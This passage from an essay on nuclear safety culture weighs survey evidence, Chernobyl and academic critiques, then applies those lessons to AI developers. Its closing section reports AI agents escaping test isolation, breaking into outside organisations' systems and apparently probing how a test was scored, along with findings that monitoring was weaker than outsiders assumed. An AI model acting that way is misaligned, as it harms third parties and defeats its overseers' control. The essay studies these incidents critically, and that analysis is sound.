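Such a study can help a company choose which of its figures to watch between surveys, but it is weak evidence for a general link. All the data come from one contractor, and ten traits and 29 indicators make 290 possible pairs, of which about 15 would look significant by chance. Hammond's employer, Oak Ridge Associated Universities, also supplied the survey. King and Hammond themselves caution that correlation does not establish cause, giving the example of ice cream and sunscreen sales, which rise together because of the weather.

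### A new British survey

The Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned its own safety culture survey because it thought some existing ones might not measure what they are meant to, or predict important safety outcomes well (Shaw, 2023, *Development of a safety culture model and measure*). Sharon Clarke's team at the University of Manchester developed the new survey, the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory. In April 2023, 3,480 people at 15 of the 17 organisations that run Britain's nuclear sites completed it.

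Siegl and colleagues wanted to compare the survey scores with accidents and other safety records but found no fair way to do so. Accidents were rare, and organisations recorded lesser events differently. An organisation with a good reporting culture might look worse because its staff reported more. The researchers therefore used employees' ratings instead. The survey scores accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in how employees rated their organisation's safety performance and 17 per cent of the variation in how they rated their own safety performance.

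The 48 per cent is hard to interpret, because the same people supplied both sets of answers. Someone who likes the company will probably praise both its culture and its safety record. The team's other test is more convincing. They asked 67 of the regulator's inspectors to rate the organisations they inspected, then divided the 15 organisations into high and low performers. The high performers scored significantly better on all six parts of the survey. When the team made three groups instead of two, the top group beat the middle one only on senior leadership, accountability and reporting.

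So workers and inspectors broadly agreed about which organisations were better, although they saw them from different positions. Both groups could still be wrong, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse were when they trusted a company with a good record. The comparison also covers only fifteen organisations, which is a small number however many people answered.

British workers gave their highest marks to "challenge", meaning their readiness to question things and notice small warning signs. The average was 4.40 out of 5, which Shaw takes as a sign that levels of challenge in the industry are very high. That may be right, but the score may also reflect how people like to see themselves, and US workers gave themselves similarly high marks for personal responsibility. The average of 3.44 for confidence that managers will act on a reported concern may be more informative, since respondents had less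 reason to inflate it.

### Other industries

There is much more research on factories, construction and other ordinary workplaces. Morrow and colleagues summarise three reviews, published between 2006 and 2010, that pooled the results of earlier surveys. Safety scores correlated with accidents or injuries at −.22 to −.39, accounting for 5 to 15 per cent of the variation. They correlated more strongly with safe behaviour, at .43 to .61, but employees had reported that behaviour themselves.

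In the review by Clarke, who later led the British project, the correlation between survey scores and accidents was .35 in six studies that surveyed people first and counted accidents afterwards, compared with .22 in 25 studies that looked back at past accidents. If accidents merely made people gloomier about safety, the second figure should have been larger. Six studies are not many, but they count against the idea that the scores only reflect past events.

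A five-year study by the psychologists Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin suggests how the effect might work. Groups with a better safety climate became more motivated to work safely, and then behaved more safely. Safer behaviour was associated with fewer accidents the following year, though the climate score did not predict accidents directly. This could be because other factors and chance affect each step, weakening the link between safety climate and later outcomes.

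Safety scores correlate with injuries in other industries, but in the 2010 survey of nuclear plants, injuries were the only outcome with no significant correlation in either year. The most likely reason is that US nuclear plants have very few injuries. The average rate was one accident per thousand full-time workers per year, so most plants would have had none or one, and the difference would have been largely luck. Burns and falls also have different causes from reactor accidents, so a plant that is strict about handrails may still be careless about valves.

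### Why accidents can't settle the question

Meltdowns are too rare to test a safety culture survey against. Suppose that ten of the roughly 95 US reactors have terrible safety cultures and that each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of core damage, while each of the other 85 has a tenth of that risk, or 1 in 20,000. A researcher who correctly identified all ten and watched them for a decade would still have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing no accident at any of them. If an accident did happen, it would be almost as likely to happen at one of the 85 good reactors as at one of the ten bad ones, because there are so many more good ones.

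Researchers therefore use more frequent events as proxies, such as shutdowns, inspection findings and human errors. This assumes that the habits behind small failures also lead to large ones. The assumption is plausible and fits both Davis-Besse and Peach Bottom, but two cases chosen after the event can't establish it. A later section discusses the objection that investigators find a bad culture after an accident because they look for one.

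Proxies can also reward the wrong behaviour. A crew that shuts a reactor down by hand because the instruments look odd does what INPO asks but adds to the plant's count of sudden shutdowns. This kind of noise may explain why some of the correlations are modest, in which case the real relationship is stronger than it looks.

### No pass mark, and ways to cheat

Nobody knows what score a safe plant needs. The average in the 2010 survey was 5.61 out of 7, so people generally agreed with favourable statements about their plants. Morrow and colleagues did not set a score that separates healthy cultures from unhealthy ones, and noted that organisations with quite different cultures might be equally safe. To set a pass mark, researchers would need to know the score below which accidents become markedly more likely, but there have been too few accidents to estimate it.

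The Office for Nuclear Regulation instead gives each part of its survey a "score to investigate", set one standard deviation below the industry average. For workers' confidence that managers will act on their reports, the average across organisations is 3.64 and the score to investigate is 3.32. About 15 per cent of organisations would normally fall below a threshold set this way, however good or bad the industry is as a whole. Like INPO's peer reviews, this method can identify an organisation that has fallen behind the others, but not a weakness they all share.

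The regulator also warns against applying these figures to small teams, where one dissatisfied person can pull the average down. The survey is therefore harder to use on a single control room crew.

Any of these measures becomes less trustworthy once something important depends on it. If a survey affected a plant's inspections or its managers' bonuses, managers could run it just after a pay rise, or remind staff that a poor result would mean months of extra meetings. Workers might then give high scores without believing them. NEI also lets each site's leaders choose which data their panel examines. Leaders who wanted a reassuring answer could leave out the most worrying sources, though the NRC's inspectors might notice.

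Figures can also change for reasons unrelated to culture. The Energy Facility Contractors Group represents companies that run sites for the Department of Energy. Its *Proposed Safety Culture Measures and Monitoring* (2020) points out that a fault in the reporting software can stop people from raising issues, so a manager who sees fewer reports has to find out why. The paper advises sites to start with the data they already have and learn its limits before trying to design a perfect set of measures.

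People are most likely to answer a survey honestly when a bad result will lead to a conversation rather than a penalty. This gives the NRC a practical reason, besides Apostolakis's objection in principle, to leave the monitoring of values to the plants. But a frank conversation may be least likely at the plants that most need one.

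## Is poor safety culture a cause of accidents or a label applied afterwards?

Poor safety culture can be a cause of an accident or a label applied afterwards, and accident reports often don't show which. If investigators infer that a plant had a poor safety culture only because it had an accident, that conclusion doesn't explain the accident. The claim that poor culture was a cause is much stronger if someone assessed the culture beforehand and can say how it led to the damage. Few claims about major accidents meet both conditions. The term "safety culture" came into use after Chernobyl, and even the claim about that accident meets them only partly.

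### Two explanations of Chernobyl

When INSAG put most of the blame on the operators in 1986, it relied on an account by Soviet experts that left out a fault in the reactor's control rods. INSAG found the account plausible and, as it later admitted, "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios". Its 1992 IAEA report, INSAG-7, shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design.

Water carried heat out of this type of reactor and also slowed the reaction by absorbing neutrons. When the water boiled, the reaction could speed up, making more steam and speeding it up further. Control rods should have stopped this, but each rod had a length of graphite below it. When the rod was fully out, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water underneath. As the rod began to descend, the graphite displaced that water and briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the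 core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

INSAG thought the emergency shutdown itself had probably been decisive in destroying the Chernobyl reactor, because the crew had withdrawn almost all the control rods.

Engineers had discovered the fault in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and said he would change the design, but he didn't. Nobody imposed his proposed limits on pulling rods fully out. Many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

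The IAEA's advisers also reconsidered what the operators had done:

| INSAG's view in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The crew broke a rule against running below 700 megawatts | There was no such rule, though there should have been |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved this, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required them to block it at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor a little sooner |
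| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums | They did not |
| They had too few control rods in the core | This was true, but they probably did not know the figure or why it mattered so much |

A computer about 50 metres from the control desk calculated the figure for the rods, and each calculation took 10 to 15 minutes. INSAG still judged the crew harshly for changing the test on the spot and running it at 200 megawatts when they couldn't reach the planned 700.

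Some people disputed the new account too. INSAG had kept the idea that a high flow of cooling water had caused boiling right at the bottom of the core, but an article in Nuclear Engineering International rejected it.

### What "culture" adds to the design flaw

INSAG concluded that the Chernobyl accident resulted from a deficient safety culture, both at the plant and throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors. The control rods and the unstable reactor explain the explosion without reference to culture. Safety culture is meant to explain why a fault that engineers knew about in 1983 was still there in 1986.

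The IAEA's INSAG report lists nine broad problems that contributed to the Chernobyl disaster, and the ninth is a "general lack of safety culture". The other eight are more specific and include a weak regulator that was not independent, the lack of a proper design review by anyone outside the design organisation, and plants not learning about one another's accidents. It is hard to see what the ninth adds to these eight, which look like the evidence for it.

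INSAG also kept its diagnosis of poor safety culture after the known facts changed considerably. In 1986 it took the crew's violations as evidence of a poor culture. When several of these turned out not to be violations, it extended the diagnosis to the whole industry. For example, it still counted the disabled cooling system as a sign of poor culture, because the crew had run the reactor for 11 hours without it. INSAG may have been right both times, but if it would have reached the same diagnosis on either set of facts, neither set really tested the diagnosis.

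INSAG also assumed that practices at Chernobyl were typical of Soviet plants. If they were, culture could explain why all reactors of this design were at risk, but not why only this one exploded.

The best evidence for the cultural explanation predates the accident. A reactor of this type had an accident at Leningrad in 1975, another at Chernobyl had a fuel failure in 1982, and the discovery at Ignalina followed. Each time the response was slight, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident. Someone who knew this history in 1984 could have predicted that the industry would neglect the next warning too.

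The pattern also has a plausible explanation. In a Nuclear Engineering International interview about the Soviet reappraisal of the accident, one participant said that "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition" had made a highly successful institution self-confident and even arrogant. If "deficient safety culture" means something like this, investigators can check for it, and it suggests a remedy in addition to new control rods.

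### A concept with too many meanings

Researchers have complained for decades that they don't agree on what safety culture is. The best-known complaint is a 2000 review by Frank Guldenmund, a psychologist at Delft University of Technology, reprinted with later papers in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (Guldenmund, 2010). After some twenty years of research on safety climate and culture, he found little agreement about what causes them, what they consist of or what they lead to. Very few researchers had shown that their questionnaires measured the right thing or predicted anything. Of the 16 studies in his main table, four included no causal model, and several others offered little more than the claim that culture shapes how people behave.

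Guldenmund nevertheless uses the concept, basing his work on Schein's three levels of culture. He noticed that Schein's model can accommodate almost any observation. It fits when people's words and actions match their hidden assumptions, and also when they don't, because Schein expects such mismatches.

To get around this, Guldenmund proposes that researchers who think they have found an assumption predict where it should show itself, and then look. If the crew who sign for valve checks without looking really believe that the second check is for beginners, they should do it properly when a trainee set the valves and skip it when a veteran did. If they skip it for the trainee as well, the researchers have misread the crew, who may simply be short of time.

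Other critics think the term narrows the subject too much. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) warn that researchers who study only the part of culture that concerns safety may lose the rigour that makes culture useful to anthropologists. Engineers might instead worry that the term seems to cover everything. Reiman and Rollenhagen, in *Does the concept of safety culture help or hinder systems thinking*, doubt that the concept has given safety managers the system-wide view that many of them believe it provides.

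None of this shows that safety culture is unreal. US nuclear plants have avoided some of the confusion by agreeing on one definition and one list of traits, but that doesn't supply the causal model that Guldenmund found missing. A plant that reports a weak "questioning attitude" still needs to explain what that leads people to do and how those actions could damage a reactor.

### Who gets the blame?

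In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), Susan Silbey, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the concept of safety culture on political grounds. She found about 570 references to it in the 1990s and more than 2,250 in the eight years from 2000. She thinks it is no coincidence that the term spread while governments were weakening regulation and unions were shrinking. Regulators and unions, along with insurers and the courts, had made companies bear much of the cost of accidents. In her view, talk of culture moves the responsibility back to individuals, often the workers with the least authority. She doesn't claim that the concept's supporters intend this.

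Silbey says one is "hard-pressed to find a reference to power, group interests, conflict, or inequality" in what people write about safety culture. They tend to assume that everyone in a company wants the same thing, since nobody wants an accident. But a manager who saves money by postponing a repair does not run the same risk as the person working next to the machine.

One of her examples is the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Afterwards, a spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, Union Carbide had a similar accident at a sister plant in West Virginia, where inspectors then found hundreds of long-standing violations.

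The Upper Big Branch coal mine, also in West Virginia, is an even clearer case. Cole and colleagues recount press reports that miners knew the methane detectors were unreliable, and that some had watched engineers rewire detection equipment, under managers' supervision, so that work could go on. In April 2010 a methane explosion there killed 29 people. The miners knew about the danger, so they did not lack a questioning attitude, but they had no safe way to make the company stop.

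Silbey's objection is less damaging to the nuclear industry's version of the concept, which gives leaders the most duties. INSAG-7 shifted blame from the crew to designers and regulators. Investigators also shifted blame upwards after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. According to Silbey, BP had taken its falling personal injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe, and the company named tired workers as one cause of the accident. An independent panel used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in a report of about 150 pages, but it held BP's board responsible. The panel traced the tiredness to managers who relied on overtime instead of hiring more workers.

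So people can use the term to blame those at the top or the bottom of a company. Silbey's criticism refutes any account that stops at workers' attitudes, and it shows why it is useful to ask, when reading an accident report, who had the authority and money to act differently. It also suggests that shared values are not enough, because she argues that conflict between groups with different interests can make a technology safer. Peach Bottom supports her argument, since the sleeping crews were exposed only when contract engineers bypassed the company and went to the NRC.

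### Accidents that no culture would prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more radical objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984). As Silbey explains his theory, serious accidents are inevitable in technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw, and operators often have to infer what is happening from indirect signs. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few alternatives. When several small faults combine in a system with both features, the operators can't understand them in time. Three Mile Island, where the operators misread the effects of a stuck valve, fits this description well.

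A group of researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick replied that some organisations run dangerous technologies for years with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, among others, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. These organisations have backups for important equipment and people, train constantly, and let whoever is closest to a problem deal with it. Weick and colleagues added five habits of mind:

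- worrying about failure, including small failures
- distrusting simple explanations
- paying close attention to the work in progress
- being ready to recover from mistakes
- leaving some of the organisation's structure loose, so that people can adapt

The first three closely resemble INPO's questioning attitude. The last sits awkwardly with the nuclear industry's emphasis on following procedures.

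This research shows that dangerous work can go well for a long time, but it is weaker evidence about why. The researchers mostly chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. Silbey adds that the theory changed to fit the results. Researchers first claimed that such organisations could not risk learning by trial and error, and later that they depended on it. When an organisation with the right features had accidents anyway, researchers blamed its managers or redefined reliability. Critics find the same circularity in safety culture.

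The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on US nuclear weapons, which have never caused an accidental nuclear explosion. According to Silbey, he found a series of near misses in the archives, and military units that hid their mistakes from one another. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris. The bomber was flying because the Air Force wanted a backup in case an attack destroyed other weapons, so a measure meant to add reliability had created the danger. The design of the bombs, not the crews' habits, prevented a nuclear explosion.

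Perrow's theory refutes the claim that a good enough culture can make any technology safe. It doesn't show that culture has no effect on how often accidents happen, and INPO and the NRC need to claim only that culture has some effect. The theory is also hard to disprove, because it sets no date by which the inevitable accident must occur. And it fits some accidents badly, because people had plenty of time to understand the problem beforehand. The reactor at Chernobyl destroyed itself within seconds, but its designers had known about the flaw in its control rods for three years. The corrosion at Davis-Besse went on for at least four years.

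### Can managers change a culture?

*How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) distinguishes two views that have divided researchers since the late 1980s. In the functionalist view, culture is something an organisation has and managers can improve. In the interpretive view, culture is the way people make sense of their work together, and it grows out of everything they do. Silbey takes the interpretive view and concludes that nobody can engineer a culture to prevent accidents.

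The NRC asked Branch and Olson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to review the research so that it would have a sound basis for judging plants' plans to repair a weak culture. They found no single model or simple recipe for improving a safety culture. Attempts to change established organisations are difficult and often fail. Branch and Olson advised companies to start by finding out "why things are as they are".

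They also recommended a method from public health called a logic model, in which planners write down each step between an action and its intended result. For the crew with the valves, managers might reason as follows:

1. The schedule gives the second check its own ten minutes.
2. The second worker therefore has time to walk over to the valve.
3. Workers find more valves in the wrong position and correct them.
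4. Fewer pumps fail to start because of a closed valve.

Managers can check whether this plan works, which they couldn't do with a poster about safety culture. If supervisors see that the worker still doesn't walk over, the plan has failed at the second step for some reason other than lack of time. The managers can then try something else, such as telling the crew about a mistake a twenty-year veteran made.

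Managers can change specific practices, which is the best answer to the claim that they can't change a culture. A plant can give every worker the authority to stop a job, then count how often people use it and track what happens to them afterwards. It can also record how long it takes to answer a report. Cooper (2016), in *Navigating The Safety Culture Construct*, found that attitude surveys had only weak links to safety outcomes, while behaviour and working conditions had strong ones. Cooper works as a consultant on safety behaviour, so this conclusion suits his business, but it fits the modest correlations that researchers have found with surveys of nuclear staff.

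Even if it is practices that prevent accidents, one reason to pay attention to culture is that the same practice can succeed at one plant and fail at another. A reporting system, for example, is of little use if staff have seen a colleague treated badly for using it. Palisades had reporting systems, but people in two departments were afraid to raise concerns.

Guldenmund connects practices with beliefs by suggesting that if managers change working conditions and repeatedly show that the change makes people safer, the culture will probably adapt. This agrees with Schein's account, in which groups learn their assumptions from experience. Managers can influence a crew's assumptions only indirectly, by changing that experience. The theory is reasonable but not yet established, because few researchers have measured whether such efforts reduce accidents.

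### What a real causal claim needs

Showing that poor safety culture contributed to an accident first requires an assessment made before it. Investigators who arrive afterwards know that something went wrong, and every large plant has some neglected warnings in its files, so they can find signs of a poor culture even when it played no part. Suppose they would find such signs after 90 per cent of the accidents in which culture mattered and 80 per cent of those in which it didn't. Finding them would then multiply the odds that culture mattered by only 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1. If assessors who came before the accident would have reported such signs in 60 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, their report would triple the odds.

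For the same reason, investigators have to look at sites that had no accident. BP blamed fatigue for the explosion at Texas City, but according to Silbey, workers were just as tired at sites that had no major accident. Fatigue may still have contributed to the explosion, but it can't be the whole explanation.

The second requirement is a mechanism, a series of steps from a habit to the damage. Davis-Besse meets this requirement because records from the time show how staff explained away the signs of the leak, but the cultural diagnosis came only after the damage was discovered. The scores in the 2010 survey of US plants came before the following year's shutdowns, but nobody has traced how a low score led to any of them.

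Peach Bottom comes closest to meeting both requirements. More than two years before the NRC learned about the sleeping crews, INPO told the company that supervisors there were unwilling to correct people. That unwillingness could plausibly let a whole shift fall asleep. However, Peach Bottom is only one plant, the outcome was a forced shutdown rather than an accident, and INPO never predicted what the crews would do.

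A plant could make such a prediction about itself. If its assessors think crews have stopped reporting odd readings because supervisors mock them for it, they can write down what they expect over the next year. Those crews will still file few reports, and inspectors will keep finding faults the crews must have seen. If reports rise, or inspectors find no such faults, the assessors were wrong about the culture.

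## What would the traits require of a company building high-risk AI?

The traits would require a company to show that a model is safe before training it, using it internally or releasing it, instead of carrying on until somebody proves it dangerous. They would also require it to reward caution and to let staff stop work and report problems without harming their careers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, announced policies that resemble several of these requirements. There is much less evidence of how people inside these companies behave, and no outsider seems to have published an assessment of safety culture at any such company.

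"High-risk" has a narrower meaning in European law. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act applies the term to particular uses, such as judging job applicants. The Act uses "systemic risk" for danger that comes from what a general-purpose model can do. That danger can arise during training or while a company uses a new model for its own research, so the traits have to apply well before release.

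INPO wrote its traits for nuclear plants. The translations below are inferences, and no authority requires them:

| Trait | What it could mean at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Personal accountability | The engineer who sets up a dangerous test checks that it is really cut off from the internet. |
| Questioning attitude | Staff investigate a surprisingly good test score before they celebrate it. |
| Safety communication | Executives hear about a failed safety test as quickly as about a new record. |
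| Leadership accountability | Promotions and bonuses do not depend mainly on launch dates. |
| Decision-making | Whoever wants to start a training run shows that it is safe, and one named person answers for the decision. |
| Respectful work environment | A researcher can argue against a launch without colleagues treating it as disloyalty. |
| Continuous learning | The company changes its own tests after a rival's accident. |
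| Problem identification and resolution | Staff record small oddities in a model's behaviour, and someone looks for trends. |
| Environment for raising concerns | Staff can take a concern to someone outside their chain of managers. |
| Work processes | Nobody switches off a model's safeguards without a plan that a second person has checked. |

Most of the public evidence is about OpenAI and Anthropic because they have published the most about their own failures. A company that discloses less can look better than it is.

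### Who has to show that a model is safe?

In September, OpenAI moved towards INPO's rule on the burden of proof. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough, which the nuclear and aviation industries already use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

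OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the next steps. The company reviews a model before moving it from research to internal use, and again before releasing it. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and a monitoring system automatically halts training if a model gets online.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar as law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and governments could block either step (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He also announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January because it needed better security and better *alignment*, meaning how reliably a model behaves as people intend. The company also paused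 the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The postponement is better evidence of culture than the proposals are, because a company that waits gives something up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland's estimate concerns the danger to the world, but whether managers gave up something they wanted matters more for judging culture, and they probably did.

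INPO's rule makes the most difference when the evidence is unclear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined what Anthropic had reported about AI speeding up its own research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Under INPO's rule, Anthropic would treat the threshold as crossed until somebody ruled that out.

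Both companies have applied that rule at times. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

OpenAI's framework is less cautious about internal use. It covers released models, but it covers models used internally only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet legal requirements and has other rules for internal use, including the reviews it described in November. The company's most serious incidents of 2026 all involved models it had not released.

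A company can also treat a safety case as a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that, before Fukushima, companies and officials in Japan followed formal procedures while engaging in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. They warn that AI companies could do the same with models they use only internally. A reader of a safety case should therefore ask whether one has ever been rejected, and how that affected the schedule.

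### Who can stop a run?

Licensed operators on shift can shut down a reactor without asking an executive. OpenAI now has the technical means to do something similar. In November it described a central system that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an earlier stop mechanism had failed in September.

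The mechanism is useful only if the person on duty is willing to use it. Imagine that an alarm at three in the morning indicates that a model in training has reached an outside website. The same alarm has been false twice that week, and the run is already late. An engineer who stops the run may waste a night of very expensive computing. INPO would want her to stop it anyway, and her manager to thank her the next day even if the alarm was false again. Outsiders could learn a lot if each company published how often staff have stopped a run, how many of the alarms were false, and what happened to the people who acted on them. Neither company seems to have done so.

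Under the rules OpenAI published in 2025, a safety advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints makes the final decision. Anthropic's policy gave that decision jointly to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Both arrangements fit INPO's preference for identifiable decision-makers, though a chief executive has the strongest reasons to launch.

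### Can staff raise concerns?

INPO wants a confidential channel outside line management. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to have one since January 2026. The act also prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or the company's managers. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage.

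Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let these employees report anonymously, update them monthly on the company's response, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. These duties are more specific than the INPO traits and, unlike them, are binding.

However, the protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models might not qualify, and a contractor would not. At Peach Bottom, contractors told the NRC that the operators were asleep. Other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government, but a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

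Companies' own policies have improved since 2024. In May of that year, the news site Vox revealed that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former staff from the agreements. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also restricted criticism and said it would not enforce those terms. A year later, OpenAI was the only leading developer that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI.

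A company can have a good policy that its employees don't trust. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

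OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

These accounts are serious but hard to interpret. The two dozen sources chose to talk to a journalist and can't represent companies with thousands of employees. They described a disagreement about risk, and Mills does not report that anyone suffered retaliation. The debates could be a healthy sign, since people at a complacent company would not argue about risk. But a board could treat these accounts as the NRC treats a cluster of allegations, as a possible sign that staff have lost trust in their managers. SB 53 does not protect staff who speak to the press, so doing so is riskier for them than using official channels.

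### What have the companies learned from their incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems.

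OpenAI let METR investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August, METR found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had responded by pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety.

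On 20 September, however, a research model escaped from another restricted environment. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. A second escape within five weeks of OpenAI announcing an overhaul suggests that the first repairs were too narrow or still unfinished. Davis-Besse similarly failed to apply the lesson of its corroded valve to the reactor's lid. Unlike Davis-Besse, though, OpenAI stopped work both times.

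California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claim. If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain internal messages that show who knew about weaknesses in the isolation and what they did about them. Similar records are why so much is known about the culture at Davis-Besse.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests from the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the internet connection was real.

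Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff came across a set of records it had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic widened its search after an embarrassing omission, as INPO would want. It is less reassuring that the January incident went unnoticed for seven months, and that Anthropic found it only because an outsider had asked for records. With millions of records, using Claude to look for Claude's misbehaviour is probably unavoidable, but Claude could overlook the same kinds of misbehaviour in the records that it failed to recognise when it acted.

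Another incident occurred during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, its standard practice for such tests, but has since changed that practice.

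In all these tests, somebody had switched off or reduced a model's usual safeguards. That left isolation as almost the only barrier, a condition INPO wants workers to keep as brief as possible. That barrier failed at OpenAI and at Anthropic's partner, and the British institute had chosen to leave the connection open. The first known case was in January, so an industry that shared its near misses promptly might have noticed the pattern before July. However, Anthropic had not yet found its incident, so it could not have shared it.

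OpenAI's framework commits the company to finding the root cause of a safety incident, but says only that the company "may" carry out a retrospective "if needed". This leaves unclear how it would handle smaller events, which INPO would want it to record and learn from too.

### How self-critical are the companies' assessments?

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models and lets outsiders criticise them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes the limitations of its own arguments and Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent reviewer. The company also gave METR the internal version of the report.

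Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low. But they attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

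Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. This is good evidence that the company is willing to hear criticism, although the reviewers had only its own report to work from.

A second assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It rested on much better access than the first, including interviews with staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing. Readers can't check METR's reasoning, but they know that an outsider saw the evidence, and they learn more than the public does from INPO's confidential evaluations.

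Anthropic has since begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could notice things that reports leave out, such as whether people in a meeting laugh at a safety objection. OpenAI reassesses its framework at least once a year, but its legal department decides which factors to consider, and the company says only that it "may" seek outside advice.

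These reviews assess whether the models are dangerous and whether the safeguards work, whereas a nuclear safety culture assessment examines whether people would tell their managers if the safeguards weren't working.

### What do leaders reward?

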